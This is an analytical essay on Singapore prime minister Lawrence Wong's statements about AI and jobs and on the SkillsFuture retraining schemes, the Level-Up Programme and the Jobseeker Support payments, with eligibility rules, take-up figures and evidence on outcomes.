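# Lawrence Wong on AI and jobs, and Singapore's SkillsFuture response

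## Retraining as the first answer: SkillsFuture and the Level-Up Programme, 2023 to 2026

Lawrence Wong has been prime minister of Singapore since May 2024. He was deputy prime minister and finance minister in 2023, and was still finance minister when he presented the February 2026 budget, as The Star's *Singapore's Budget 2026* (2026) reported. Wong believes artificial intelligence will eliminate some jobs and that the state should protect workers rather than their current jobs. In policy, this has meant subsidised retraining first and, since April 2025, temporary conditional payments to people who lose their jobs.

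The retraining comes through SkillsFuture, a national system of subsidised adult training that began in 2015. Its general terms appear in the Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025), a combined reply to several members of parliament. All Singaporeans can get up to 70 per cent off the fees of industry-relevant courses, and at age 25 they receive $500 of SkillsFuture Credit to spend on training. (All sums are in Singapore dollars.)

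Government, unions and employers settle labour policy together in Singapore, an arrangement known locally as tripartism. The union side is the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), a federation with close ties to the governing People's Action Party. Wong (2023) described the federation and the party as "sibling organisations" in *DPM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2023*. Ho and Yang's *Tripartism in Action* traces the three-way arrangement in skills training back to the 1960s. In Singapore, retrenchment means the dismissal of a worker whose job the employer no longer needs. PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians, the official category for most white-collar workers (PMEs excludes technicians).

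For decades ministers declined to pay unemployment benefits, arguing that this would weaken the incentive to find work. The NTUC's motto, which Wong endorsed at the 2023 rally, is "Jobs are the best form of welfare". Retraining never faced the objection about incentives, because the person who receives the money is visibly trying to become more employable. This partly explains why the state had a large training system ten years before it had a standing national payment for people who lose their jobs.

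### The argument in 2023 and 2024

Wong began his May Day speech with protectionism, the rerouting of foreign investment and the subsidies that large economies were offering to manufacturers, and turned to AI only later. He told the unions that Germany was negotiating $10 billion of support for a single Intel plant, almost double what Singapore's trade ministry would spend that year on growing the whole economy. Singapore could not outbid such countries, he said, so it would have to rely on ingenuity, hard work and labour peace.

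Wong presented retraining as part of Forward Singapore, a national review of the social compact that he was leading. He promised to step up SkillsFuture and make lifelong learning a pillar of the compact with workers. He spoke first about people in technical and vocational roles, and raised AI only when he turned to professionals, managers and executives (PMEs). He joked that he had asked ChatGPT what to say at the rally but had to write the speech himself. He then said that the algorithms would improve, machines would take over more human tasks, and highly trained workers would be affected too. His example was Aminah Mohamed Lah, who had worked for 20 years in administrative roles such as finance and procurement, took a nine-month programme in coding and data science, and became a business analyst at a bank.

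The argument rests on Wong's premise that technology makes existing jobs obsolete and that new, more productive jobs replace them. He did not defend this premise at length. If it holds, workers need to move into the new jobs, and training is a sensible way to help them. But if there are too few new jobs, better-trained workers will compete for the same openings. Wong did not address that possibility, although he mentioned that the review was looking at more help for people who lose their jobs.

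Wong announced funding for retraining in his February 2024 budget speech. In the chapter on workers, published by the Ministry of Finance as *D. Equipping Our Workers For Life*, he introduced a training credit limited to courses with better employability outcomes. He also offered everyone aged 40 and over a second subsidised full-time diploma, which he called "another bite of the education subsidy". Both measures became part of the SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme.

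The matching chapter of Singapore's 2025 Budget speech, *D. Equipping Workers Throughout Life*, now opens with AI. Wong told Parliament that AI models could write better code than many experts, that it was hard to predict which jobs the technology would affect, and that the government could not "save every job" but would invest in every worker. He was defending the programme he had introduced in 2024, and AI gave him a stronger reason for it. That the programme came first matters when judging how well it fits AI in particular.

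### What the Level-Up Programme pays for

Since 1 May 2024, every citizen aged 40 or over has had a $4,000 credit for course fees, with no expiry date. People can spend ordinary SkillsFuture Credit on a subscription to an online learning site, but they can spend the $4,000 only on courses from a selected list: diplomas, post-diploma courses and degrees, shorter units that build towards them, courses tied to the wage ladders in certain low-paid sectors, and the SkillsFuture Career Transition Programmes, which train people for a new field for up to twelve months and then help them find work in it. By September 2025 the list had over 7,000 courses.

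The subsidies probably help people more than the credit does. According to SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency that ran the scheme, people aged 40 and over can get up to 90 per cent off course fees. A 90 per cent subsidy on a $20,000 course leaves $2,000 to pay, which uses half the credit. A 35-year-old on the general 70 per cent subsidy would owe $6,000 for the same course and have only ordinary credit to put towards it.

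For someone with a mortgage and children, though, the larger cost of a long course is often lost pay. The SkillsFuture Mid-Career Training Allowance, available for full-time training from April 2025, pays half of a person's average income over the latest twelve months on record, with a floor of $300 and a ceiling of $3,000 a month. Someone who earned $4,000 a month gets $2,000. The ceiling applies to anyone who earned more than $6,000, so a manager on $9,000 gets a third of former pay. A person with no income in those twelve months does not qualify. The allowance can be drawn for 24 months in a lifetime, up to a total of $72,000. Only about 700 of the 7,000 courses qualified in September 2025, and master's degrees did not, because the Ministry of Education did not want to encourage a "paper chase".

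Since March 2026, people who study part-time while working have been able to claim a flat $300 a month, which the government intends for learning expenses rather than lost wages. It expected this to help 10,000 people a year. According to Temasek Polytechnic's *Investing in Yourself*, the 24-month limit covers full-time and part-time training combined. So someone who draws the allowance throughout a two-year part-time diploma has none left for a full-time course if they are later retrenched.

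The Ministry of Education's reply gives two reasons for starting this support at 40. People in mid-career finished their original qualifications many years ago, so their skills may be more likely to be out of date, and their family and work duties make long courses harder for them. Kenneth Tiong, the member for Aljunied, had objected in his question that skills go out of date at every age. The ministry answered that people in their thirties still had the general subsidies, and that lower-wage workers among them would get a separate allowance. The Ministry of Manpower's *Enhanced Workfare Skills Support Scheme to provide up to $18,000 per year* describes that parallel scheme, which covers training from March 2026. The reason about family duties is sound whatever the technology. The one about old qualifications is weaker for AI, because a tool that does an analyst's work does it regardless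 of when the analyst graduated, and a 33-year-old analyst on a middling salary gets neither allowance.

### Who has used it

In the programme's first year, to 30 April 2025, over 36,000 citizens used the $4,000 credit and claimed more than $24 million, or roughly $670 each, about a sixth of what they had. Among people claiming credit, the number on Career Transition Programmes rose from around 1,500 to around 8,500, and the number on full qualifications from around 3,000 to around 7,000. Because these figures come from claims data, part of the rise may be people who would once have paid for the same course themselves. SkillsFuture Singapore's *SkillsFuture Year-In-Review 2024* (2025), which counts learners whether or not they used credit, shows enrolment in the wider group of career-oriented courses rising by about 20 per cent, from 95,000 in 2023 to 112,000 in 2024. It also shows the number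 of learners on IT-related courses, including AI courses, rising from 34,000 to 96,000.

The number of beneficiaries kept growing. In his February 2026 Budget speech, in the section *D. Build A Resilient And Skilled Workforce*, Wong said more than 60,000 people aged 40 and over had benefited. Lianhe Zaobao's *技能创前程进阶计划扩大范围 12月起新增140课程可用培训补助* (2026) reported newer figures that Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, gave that October. By 30 June, about 80,000 people had used the credit and over 11,000 had received the training allowance. Well over a million people are eligible, so most people over 40 have not used the credit, and very few have taken the sort of long break from work that the allowance is meant to support.

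In that speech, Wong also cited the more than 600,000 people who trained with SkillsFuture support in 2025 as a sign that Singaporeans were embracing lifelong learning. Three days earlier, SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) had put the total at 606,000, up from 555,000, and attributed part of the increase to people using an older one-off credit before it expired on 31 December 2025. The most popular subjects that year were information and communications, food and beverages, and security. The number of employers sending staff for training fell slightly, from 24,000 to 23,000, even though AI was thought to be making training more urgent.

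### Whether it gets people into work

The government's main evidence is a placement rate. Of the almost 4,300 unemployed people who took a Career Transition Programme between June 2022 and December 2024, about 55 per cent found jobs within six months of finishing. The rate was 51 per cent among all 15,000 people who completed a programme by June 2025, including those who already had work and moved to a new role. Results were worse in technology, the field that a worker worried about AI might most naturally turn to. In an April reply, the Ministry of Education (2026) reported that 44 per cent of 8,000 people who completed programmes related to information and communications technology had found new roles or employment within six months. Excluding those 8,000 raises the rate for everyone else to close to 60 per cent, though this is a rough estimate because the periods differ by three months.

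None of these figures shows how much the training helped. Some of the 55 per cent would have found work anyway. People who finish a course of several months are probably more determined than the average jobseeker, which raises the rate, but the course also takes months away from job hunting, which lowers it. Without a comparison group of similar people who did not train, the 55 per cent rate could reflect a large benefit, a small one or none.

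Earlier Singaporean schemes have been better tested. *Returns To Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* (2019), published by the Ministry of Trade and Industry, examined a national system of work credentials in which people take short modules that can build up to a full qualification. Compared with a control group, real wages in the year after training were 0.8 per cent higher for people who took modules and 5.8 per cent higher for those with a full qualification. These estimates cannot be applied to the Career Transition Programmes, which are newer and run much longer than a single module.

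A second study covers the Career Conversion Programme, in which employers hire jobseekers and then train them. *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore’s Place-And-Train Career Conversion Programme* (2025) estimated that the programme raised participants' wages by 2.5 per cent in the year of placement and by 5.8 to 6.5 per cent over the next four years, and improved employment retention by 3.9 percentage points. Older workers gained more, which is encouraging for a policy that starts at 40. Workers who were not PMETs also gained more, so the benefits may be smaller for the people most at risk if AI mainly threatens office work. The results may also not carry over to Career Transition Programmes, which train people before they have a job and do not guarantee them one.

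The Institute for Adult Learning (2025), a research institute at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, is more doubtful about courses in general. It found that structured training alone does not lead to significant wage gains, and that formal education, occupation and job design strongly influence how people build skills. This can be reconciled with the wage gains above, which were tiny for short modules and larger where the training came with a full qualification or a job. Together, the studies support Wong's decision not to let the $4,000 be spent on short casual courses, but they offer much less support for training people first and hoping that employers follow.

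Recent government policy fits this evidence. In the Singapore Budget speech of 2026, Wong announced the merger of SkillsFuture Singapore, which handled courses, with Workforce Singapore, which handled job matching. The two had been a single agency until 2016, according to the Civil Service College's *The Evolving SkillsFuture Movement*. In September the merged Skills and Workforce Development Agency launched over 200 AI courses, and eligible citizens who attend one get six months of free access to premium AI tools (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). The Level-Up list has also grown. In *COS Highlights 2026* (2026), SkillsFuture Singapore promised around 200 more full work qualifications from the last quarter of the year. The batch added on 1 December contains about 80 of these, plus about 60 industry-backed courses in finance, technology and the maritime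 trades, one of which combines intensive technology training with a job placement. That brings the list to about 7,700.

There is little data on pay after retraining. In August 2026, Hamid Razak, a member of parliament, asked whether the government tracks how many mid-career people end up in lower-paid or entry-level work after retraining. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) says that some "may experience initial wage reductions" when they enter a new field, but may do better in the longer run. It reports that about nine in ten participants in the Career Conversion Programme stayed employed for at least 24 months, and about seven in ten earned more than their last salary. For the Career Transition Programmes, which the $4,000 credit can pay for, it gives only the placement rate of about one in two. The Ministry of Education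 (2025) had listed wage changes among the outcomes it uses to judge training. Yet in April 2026 it told Parliament that it had not tracked the wages of the 8,000 technology trainees, because many factors can affect what a person earns.

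## A first payment to people who lose their jobs: Jobseeker Support, 2023 to early 2026

The Level-Up Programme pays people who train. Until April 2025, Singapore had no standing national payment for people who had lost a job and were only looking for another. Lee Hsien Loong, Wong's predecessor as prime minister, gave the official view in 2020: "the best unemployment insurance is, in fact, the assurance of another job." Bangkok Post's *Singapore offers unemployment support in key shift ahead of vote* quoted him four years later.

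The SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme is a partial retreat from that view. It pays up to $6,000 over six months to lower- and middle-income people who lost their jobs involuntarily and are looking for work.

### How the government changed its position

Lee announced in August 2023 that help was coming for workers who lost their jobs as the market shifted, often because of automation or AI, according to MyCareersFuture, a government jobs site. Wong explained the reasoning a month later in a speech to the country's economists, *DPM Lawrence Wong at the Economic Society of Singapore Annual Dinner 2023* (Wong, 2023). He recalled that his mother, a teacher, had typed all her exam papers on a typewriter, never grew comfortable with a computer, and retired early at 55. He said AI would be more disruptive than the computer had been, and that chief executives were telling him the disruption had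 already begun. He expected many more workers, including PMETs, to find their roles becoming obsolete.

He then turned to unemployment benefits. He repeated the government's old worry about incentives, but said it had reconsidered because the economy was changing faster. He said Singapore did not need an insurance scheme and could instead have "a Government-funded benefit, appropriately sized", tied to training and job search.

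If benefits tempt people to stay unemployed, as the old objection holds, they will do so however quickly jobs disappear. But when jobs disappear faster, more people go through a spell without pay, so having no benefit does more harm. Wong still accepted the objection, so he limited the payment's size and duration and attached conditions to it.

In his February 2024 budget speech, Wong promised temporary support for the involuntarily unemployed "while they undergo training or look for better-fitting jobs" (quoted in Mothership, 2024). He announced the sum, $6,000, that August in his first big speech as prime minister, *National Day Rally 2024* (Wong, 2024). He presented the payment as an alternative to unemployment insurance, much as Singapore had created Workfare, a top-up for low-paid workers, instead of welfare. He said recipients must also do their part through training, career coaching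 and job matching.

Wong credited the NTUC with championing the idea. According to *The SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme*, an explainer by the youth policy group MAJU, NTUC secretary-general Ng Chee Meng said in 2024 that the scheme followed about ten years of negotiation with the Ministry of Manpower, and that the two sides did not always agree. The union campaign therefore began years before generative AI. As with the Level-Up Programme, AI strengthened the case for a policy people already wanted for other reasons.

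The ministry gave its fullest defence of the design to members of parliament that September. The Ministry of Manpower's *Oral Answer to PQs on SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme* (2024) says the aim is to let people hold out for a job that suits them, rather than take the first one on offer because they need the money. The ministry also had a practical reason to avoid insurance, as it feared that employers would recover the cost by cutting wages or by no longer paying retrenchment benefits.

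So the ministry wanted people to search somewhat longer than they otherwise would, but not much longer. A payment large enough to let someone turn down a poor offer may also let them turn down a decent one, and the ministry has not explained how it chose $6,000 as the amount that would avoid this.

### Who qualifies

Applications opened to citizens on 15 April 2025 and to permanent residents in the first quarter of 2026. Hazel Poa, an opposition member of parliament, had asked why permanent residents should get the same benefit as citizens. The ministry answered that permanent residents already received the same career matching and job conversion help.

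An applicant must be at least 21 and have lost a job for reasons outside their control. The *Factsheet on SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme* lists retrenchment, business closure, dismissal, and termination because of illness, injury or accident. The applicant must also have worked in Singapore for at least six of the previous twelve months, and have been out of work for a month before receiving a payout. Recipients must wait three years after their last payout before applying again.

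Average past earnings must not exceed $5,000 a month. The average counts only months with earnings, so a gap in employment does not bring a higher earner under the ceiling. Someone who earned $8,000 a month for seven months and nothing for five has an average of $8,000, not $4,667. In 2024 the ceiling was slightly above the median income of resident workers, and the ministry estimated that more than six in ten involuntarily unemployed residents could benefit.

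The eligible share is much lower among older white-collar workers. About 20 per cent of retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59 were eligible in the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026). When Wong argued for a benefit in 2023, he named both PMETs and workers in their forties and fifties, but the ceiling excludes most people who are in both groups. Critics of the scheme focused mainly on the ceiling in 2026, and by that November the government was considering paying more people, and for longer, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026).

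Applicants must also pass a wealth test based on the annual value of their home, which is an estimate of the rent it would fetch in a year. The limit is $31,000. The ministry first set it at $25,000, in line with other social schemes, and that limit covered about three-quarters of homes, including all public housing flats. Yip Hon Weng, another member of parliament, worried about older workers whose inherited or long-held homes had risen in annual value past the limit. The ministry said it would consider appeals case by case.

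The annual value limit for social support schemes will rise from $31,000 to $32,000 on 1 March 2027. *One-off property tax rebate for all owner-occupied homes in 2027* (Lai and Leong, 2026) names tax vouchers, health insurance subsidies and Workfare as schemes that use the limit, but does not name Jobseeker Support. The Ministry of Finance's *Government Raises Annual Value Threshold for Social Support Schemes from January 2025* (2024), which announced the previous rise from $25,000 to $31,000, did not name Jobseeker Support either, but the scheme opened a few months later with the higher limit. Jobseeker Support will probably adopt the $32,000 limit too, but the government has not said so, and the limit remains $31,000 for now.

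### What it pays, and what training pays

Payments start at $1,500 and then decrease. Poa had asked about this too, and the ministry replied that a larger first payment reassures people, while smaller later ones encourage them to start sooner if they find a suitable job. No monthly payment can exceed the person's past monthly pay, and payments stop once the person has a new job. People can earn up to $1,500 a month from temporary work and still qualify, according to *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme*, a consumer guide from DollarsAndSense.

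Recipients qualify for each payment by collecting points for activities such as applying for jobs, seeing a career coach, updating an online résumé or attending a networking session. According to MAJU, the monthly target is 10 points for the first three months and 5 for the next three. Points roll over if someone misses a target, but the six-month limit is not extended, so someone who starts slowly can lose a payment.

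The table shows the maximum payment for someone who earned $5,000 a month. The last column adds the training allowance, which pays half of past income to citizens aged 40 or over in an approved full-time course.

| Month | Points needed | Jobseeker Support | Share of past pay | With training allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1,500 | 30% | $4,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $1,250 | 25% | $3,750 |
| 3 | 10 | $1,000 | 20% | $3,500 |
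| 4 to 6, each month | 5 | $750 | 15% | $3,250 |
| Total | | $6,000 | 20% | $21,000 |

People can draw Jobseeker Support and a training allowance at the same time. The Ministry of Manpower's *Examples of how JS complements other social and employment assistance measures* describes this same case, in which the person receives a $15,000 training allowance on top of the $6,000, provided they keep looking for work during the course. Eligible training itself counts as one of the accepted activities, so this condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. One recipient, Rahmat Mohamad, said he drew a training allowance and social assistance alongside his jobseeker payments, and that this support carried him through his hardest period.

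Over six months, the state pays this person two and a half times as much to study as to look for work. The training allowance stays at $2,500 a month and can last up to two years, whereas the jobseeker payment halves by the fourth month and ends after the sixth. A 45-year-old manager who loses a job paying $9,000 a month is above the income ceiling for the jobseeker payment, but can get $3,000 a month for taking an approved full-time course.

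This order of priorities suits someone whose occupation is disappearing. It suits an experienced accountant less well if accountants are still in demand and the next opening is three months away. A long course would then needlessly delay the accountant's return to work, but the allowance makes it tempting. Most workers under 40 do not have this choice because they are not eligible for the training allowance.

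The payment replaces a larger share of lost pay for people on low wages. $6,000 is 40 per cent of six months' pay for someone who earned $2,500 a month, and two-thirds for someone who earned $1,500.

Many retrenched workers also get a lump sum from their employer, usually between two weeks' and a month's pay for each year of service, depending on the company's finances. Employers do not always pay. According to *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* (Ng, 2026), the manpower ministry is considering limits on grants or foreign workers for employers that can afford the benefit but withhold it. Jobseeker Support therefore matters most to people with short service or a bankrupt employer.

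### The first year

From April to August 2025, over 7,200 people applied for Jobseeker Support and the government approved almost 2,900 applications, or 40 per cent. Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, gave these figures in a written reply that September, according to The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme*. By the end of the year, the government had received more than 10,000 applications and approved over 4,000, according to Batam News Asia's *Jobseeker Support in Singapore*, a summary of Singaporean press reports.

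Those totals imply fewer than 3,000 applications in the last four months of the year, a much slower pace than before. A temporary concession probably increased the early numbers. People who had lost their jobs since April 2024 were exempt from the six-month work rule if they applied by 15 June 2025, according to Workforce Singapore's *Lower- and Middle-Income involuntarily unemployed can apply for SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme* (2025). The approval rate hardly changed after applications slowed.

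More than 3,500 people had benefited by the end of 2025, and over 1,800 of them, about half, have since found new roles, according to the Ministry of Manpower (2026). It is hard to tell whether the payment helped them, because roughly half of all retrenched workers find a job within six months anyway (Ng gives a recent rate of 54.9 per cent). The comparison doesn't show that the scheme failed either, because the groups and periods differ. The ministry's stated purpose was better-fitting jobs, and the number of people in new roles doesn't measure fit. Figures on pay and on how long people stayed would be a fairer test.

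The scheme looks small beside the government's forecast. The Star's *Job seeker support to start from April 2025* (August 2024) reported that about 60,000 residents a year could benefit. That figure is better read as an estimate of how many people would qualify each year, whether or not they applied. MAJU instead treats it as a target and concludes that the scheme fell far short.

The 40 per cent approval rate is a share of all applicants, many of whom did not meet the rules, so it does not show what share of eligible people got help. That share was about 7 per cent, based on the 4,000 approvals and the forecast of 60,000, or 9 per cent after allowing for a first year of only eight and a half months. Even the 9 per cent is slightly too low, because the forecast covered all residents and only citizens could apply in 2025.

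Even if Workforce Singapore, the agency then in charge, had approved every application, it would have reached only about 10,000 people, so strict assessment cannot explain most of the gap. Either most eligible people never applied or the forecast was much too high. Some will have found work within the first month, before any payment was due, and others may not have known about the scheme. Tan promised to raise awareness and urged employers to help retrenched staff apply.

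But retrenchment accounts for only part of the 60,000. Ng reports about 4,800 retrenchments in the third quarter of 2026, the most since the pandemic, and even four such quarters would total fewer than 20,000. The forecast seems to include many people who lose their jobs individually, through dismissal or illness, and they are harder to reach than a group leaving the same employer on the same day.

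### People outside the rules

Tan listed three main reasons for rejection: the applicant had not lost the job involuntarily, had earned more than $5,000 a month on average, or had worked for fewer than six of the past twelve months. MAJU names the income ceiling as the biggest reason, but Tan listed the involuntary-loss requirement first, and Batam News Asia describes it as the most common problem.

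Tan told Parliament that the government had "held the line" on that test, because the scheme is for people who were made unemployed and not for "those who have chosen to leave". The agency contacts former employers to check claims where necessary. Without the test, the state would be paying people to resign, which is close to what ministers had always feared from unemployment benefits.

It is harder to decide whether someone who resigned under pressure qualifies, because an application supported only by a resignation letter fails. Jobseeker Support also excludes workers who see that software is taking over their jobs and resign before they are dismissed, although Wong's wider message encourages that kind of foresight.

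Freelancers are also outside the scheme. Edward Chia, a member of parliament, asked whether it could cover people on contracts with no guarantee of renewal. Tan replied that freelancers decide whether to accept a contract knowing that it may not be renewed. That reason is weak by itself, because employees also know that they may be retrenched, and knowing about the risk doesn't make the loss voluntary. A better reason is that an agency cannot easily tell a freelancer who found no more work from one who wanted a break. MAJU cites the economist Walter Theseira on the risk that a wider scheme would pay people who are not involuntarily unemployed.

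Contract workers can qualify if the employer ends the contract early, and so can people dismissed during probation. Employees may also claim when a sole proprietor's shop closes. Business owners cannot claim, and the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on SkillsFuture JS* confirms that this includes sole proprietors whose shops close.

The six-month work rule excludes most of the long-term unemployed. In 2025, Singapore had about 14,600 long-term unemployed people who had previously held jobs, and most of the long-term unemployed were 50 or older. Tan defended the rule by saying that the scheme is meant for people who have recently lost jobs and that other kinds of support may serve the long-term unemployed better. Economists cited by Batam News Asia partly agree. They recommend targeted retraining, structured job matching and wage support over temporary cash alone, because employers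 see a long gap in work as a bad sign and repeated rejection wears down jobseekers' confidence.

The training allowance, however, requires some income in the latest twelve months on record. A 55-year-old who has searched for work for well over a year can therefore use the $4,000 credit to pay for a course, but may have neither the allowance nor Jobseeker Support to live on while taking it.

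## What Wong says AI will do to jobs, August 2025 to October 2026

Both schemes were already running when Wong made AI and jobs a main theme of his national speeches. Between August 2025 and October 2026, he became less sure that new jobs would appear by themselves and made firmer promises to workers.

### From "jobs, jobs, and jobs" to "every worker"

In *National Day Rally 2025*, the prime minister's main policy speech of the year, Wong (2025) compared AI with the office computers of the 1980s and the internet of the 1990s, both of which Singapore had adopted early. He said some jobs would disappear and new ones would replace them. Many people feared that AI, unlike those earlier technologies, might replace entire jobs. Wong said economic strategy was about "jobs, jobs, and jobs", and assured them that the government would not rush headlong into new technology and would redesign jobs together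 with the unions. The port operator PSA, for example, had retrained crane operators to supervise several cranes and vehicles remotely.

Six months later he was less reassuring about the economics. In his reply to Parliament on 26 February 2026, published by Singapore Budget as the *Budget Debate Round-Up Speech*, he said growth and employment used to move together more closely, but the fastest-growing industries now compete worldwide with few staff. Manufacturing contributed about 20 per cent of GDP over the past decade, yet its share of employment fell from 14 per cent in 2015 to about 12 per cent. Manufacturing, finance, information technology and professional services together provide only around 30 per cent of jobs.

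Wong went on to say that earlier waves of technology had created more jobs than they destroyed, but "there is no economic law that says this will always happen". In 2023 he had not addressed the possibility of too few new jobs. Now he acknowledged it and promised that Singapore would not have jobless growth, meaning growth that does not bring more or better jobs. Since he had just said that nothing guarantees such jobs, he was committing the government to ensure that growth brings them.

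Wong (2026) gave the best-known version of this message on 1 May, in *PM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2026*. He told the unions that change would come faster than anything people had seen before and that he could not promise there would be no disruption. The government might not be able to protect every job, he said, but "we will protect every worker". He also promised new and better jobs. Five days later, Parliament unanimously backed a motion against jobless growth.

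Wong did not define protection, which could mean a guaranteed income, a guaranteed job or a place on a course. These would cost the state very different amounts. The measures he listed were a new agency for training and job matching, a stronger SkillsFuture and Jobseeker Support. In practice, the pledge covers help finding the next job and a small payment in the meantime.

In June, Wong said "no one knows" what will happen with AI and jobs (The Online Citizen, *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures*, 2026), but he thought that people underestimate their capacity to create new roles. That month he also gave a local reason for optimism, which was that AI could raise productivity where labour is short (Devaraj, *AI can be ‘game changer’ in cities like S’pore*, 2026). In such a city, AI takes over some work that employers could not find people to do.

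### The argument and the spreadsheet

Wong's case across these speeches has five premises:

1. Singapore cannot afford to keep AI out, because investment and capable firms would go elsewhere.
2. AI will remove some jobs, and will do so faster than earlier technologies did.
3. New and better jobs will follow.
4. Workers will share in the gains only if government, employers and unions make a deliberate effort.
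5. Workers must do their part by learning to use AI.

Few people in Singapore's debate dispute that a small trading economy has to adopt AI. The policy depends most on the premise about new jobs, which is much more open to doubt.

Wong supports that premise mainly with history. He told the May Day rally that when he started work in the mid-1990s, spreadsheets such as Excel meant offices needed fewer data entry clerks. But demand grew for accountants and analysts who could use spreadsheets well. He immediately conceded that AI is far more powerful and will affect workplaces much more.

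Even if the comparison holds, it describes jobs rather than the workers the pledge is about. The growth in the number of analysts in the 1990s does not show that data entry clerks became analysts. Some may have, while others may have taken worse jobs or retired early, as Wong's mother did when computers arrived. It is also uncertain whether workers who retrain today will move into new jobs, since only about half of those who complete a Career Transition Programme find a new role within six months.

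The spreadsheet also created the kind of jobs that AI now threatens. In *Can Singapore's 'protect every worker' doctrine take on AI?* (2026), Li Jia, a labour economist at Singapore Management University, says Singapore's economy is heavily exposed to AI because so many jobs are in finance, professional services, public administration, logistics coordination and software. AI leaves heavy manual work largely untouched in the near term and tends to make the most skilled workers more valuable. It puts the most pressure on those in between: clerks, paralegals and junior analysts.

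Wong's own description of the technology supports this. He told the unions that AI agents can plan and carry out complex tasks from start to finish, so one person can run workflows that used to need entire teams. He said AI wrote 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 25 per cent two years earlier. He added that Google still pays very high salaries to good software engineers, who now spend more of their time designing systems. That supports his side, but it gives little indication of the prospects for people who are only starting to learn the trade.

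Li is fairly hopeful about what happens next. A paralegal who used to review documents could supervise AI drafts, and a junior bank analyst could check AI output. Singapore's workforce is well educated by world standards, and demand for AI skills has risen noticeably. But one paralegal supervising AI may do the work of several, just as one PSA operator now handles several cranes. The others will keep similar work only if demand for it grows enough.

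Hiring figures have so far supported Wong's view better than the comparison with spreadsheets does. In February he reported that nearly 91 per cent of employees were permanent, a record, and that vacancies outnumbered jobseekers. More than 40 per cent of openings were entry-level PMET roles. Petir's *Good jobs and housing. Building a better future for Singapore’s youth* (2026), an article on the governing party's website, put the number of entry-level PMET jobs at 39,000 in September 2025, up from 31,000 in June. The rise covers only one quarter, but together these figures suggest that AI had not caused widespread displacement by early 2026.

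They are weaker evidence about the years ahead, because many people had barely begun to use AI for substantial work. Wong said at the May Day rally that almost everyone he asks now uses it, but that many use it as a better search tool. An office where staff look things up with a chatbot cannot show what happens once agents take over whole workflows.

Singapore has also been earning money from helping to build AI. *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that in October Wong attributed three consecutive years of 5 per cent growth partly to demand for specialised chips, which also benefited logistics and professional services. Wong warned that no boom lasts forever. While this one continues, new jobs in building AI could hide job losses from its use. Retrenchments in the third quarter of 2026 were already the highest since the pandemic, though the energy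 crisis Wong had warned of in May may account for some of them.

History therefore suggests that Singapore will gain some new jobs, but not that there will be enough of them or that displaced workers will get them. Wong accepts much of this, which is why he emphasizes deliberate effort so strongly.

### The measures behind the pledge

The largest administrative change is the merged Skills and Workforce Development Agency, which the education and manpower ministries now oversee jointly. In *Speech at Second Reading of Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) Bill*, manpower minister Tan See Leng recalled that the government had separated training from job matching a decade earlier. It moved the training agency to the education ministry so that the agency could work more closely with universities and polytechnics, and kept job matching under the manpower ministry. According to Mothership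 (2026), Wong argued that faster technological change required the two systems to work "seamlessly together".

He added a more practical reason at a SkillsFuture summit on 16 September, admitting that the number of schemes and training providers could be overwhelming. He said people should not need to know which agency runs a scheme before they can get help. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported the speech in *Firms must plan for workers as they transform*. The agency now has a centre where jobseekers can get career advice and courses, and a single website for employers.

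The prime minister's main criticism at the summit was of employers. He said companies too often decide how to change their business and then leave the human resources manager to deal with the staff, which is "far too late". He told firms applying for business transformation grants to discuss workforce grants as well. That fits the evidence for retraining tied to an actual job.

The Tripartite Jobs Council is meant to provide that coordination across the economy. It brings together government, employers and unions to work on skills, jobs and AI, according to Petir's *Singapore Faces a Tougher Storm, But Will Not Leave Any Worker Behind*. Li gives it the more specific task of finding out which skills hiring managers cannot get and quickly telling the people who design courses. Large training programmes always risk preparing people for vacancies that no longer exist, and Li thinks the speed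 at which this information is passed on will matter as much as the number of training places.

Inside firms, managers and union representatives identify the skills a changing business needs and plan the training through company training committees, an idea that came from the unions. Singapore Budget's *Equipping Workers Throughout Life* lists an additional $200 million for the NTUC grant that supports these committees.

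In May, Wong gave the example of Tan Tock Seng Hospital, where senior nurses could spend over an hour planning a duty roster. They had to weigh hospital policies, each nurse's experience, family requests and the fair distribution of unpopular shifts. The healthcare union and the nursing team, including nurse manager Mo Minyi, worked with IT experts on several versions of an AI rostering tool. Planning a roster now takes 15 minutes. Wong said better rosters also allowed more nurses with family commitments to contribute.

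The nurses knew what made a roster workable, so it made sense to involve them. But rostering is a small part of nursing, and nobody's job depended on it taking an hour. A committee would have a harder time in an office where the task AI takes over fills most of someone's day.

The unions have some leverage even there. Wong said in October that they administer government grants for business transformation, and the government expects firms that use these grants to help their workers reskill. The unions have less leverage over a large company that automates with its own money.

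### Free AI tools

People who take the new AI courses get six months of premium AI tools free, which is the measure most people are likely to notice. The offer starts at age 18, so it includes younger workers, unlike the Level-Up Programme. According to Sue-Ann Tan, people can choose from tools including ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro and Microsoft 365 Personal. The NTUC separately helps its members pay for AI subscriptions.

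Kenneth Tiong had raised a related idea in November 2025, when he asked whether people could spend their SkillsFuture Credit on subscriptions to AI productivity tools, to learn by using them. The Ministry of Education's *Expanding SkillsFuture Credit Eligibility for Subscription to AI Productivity Tools* (2025) records the answer that people could already use the credit for AI courses, some of which included premium tools, and would learn by applying them to realistic problems. The 2026 scheme is more generous but still ties the benefit to a course.

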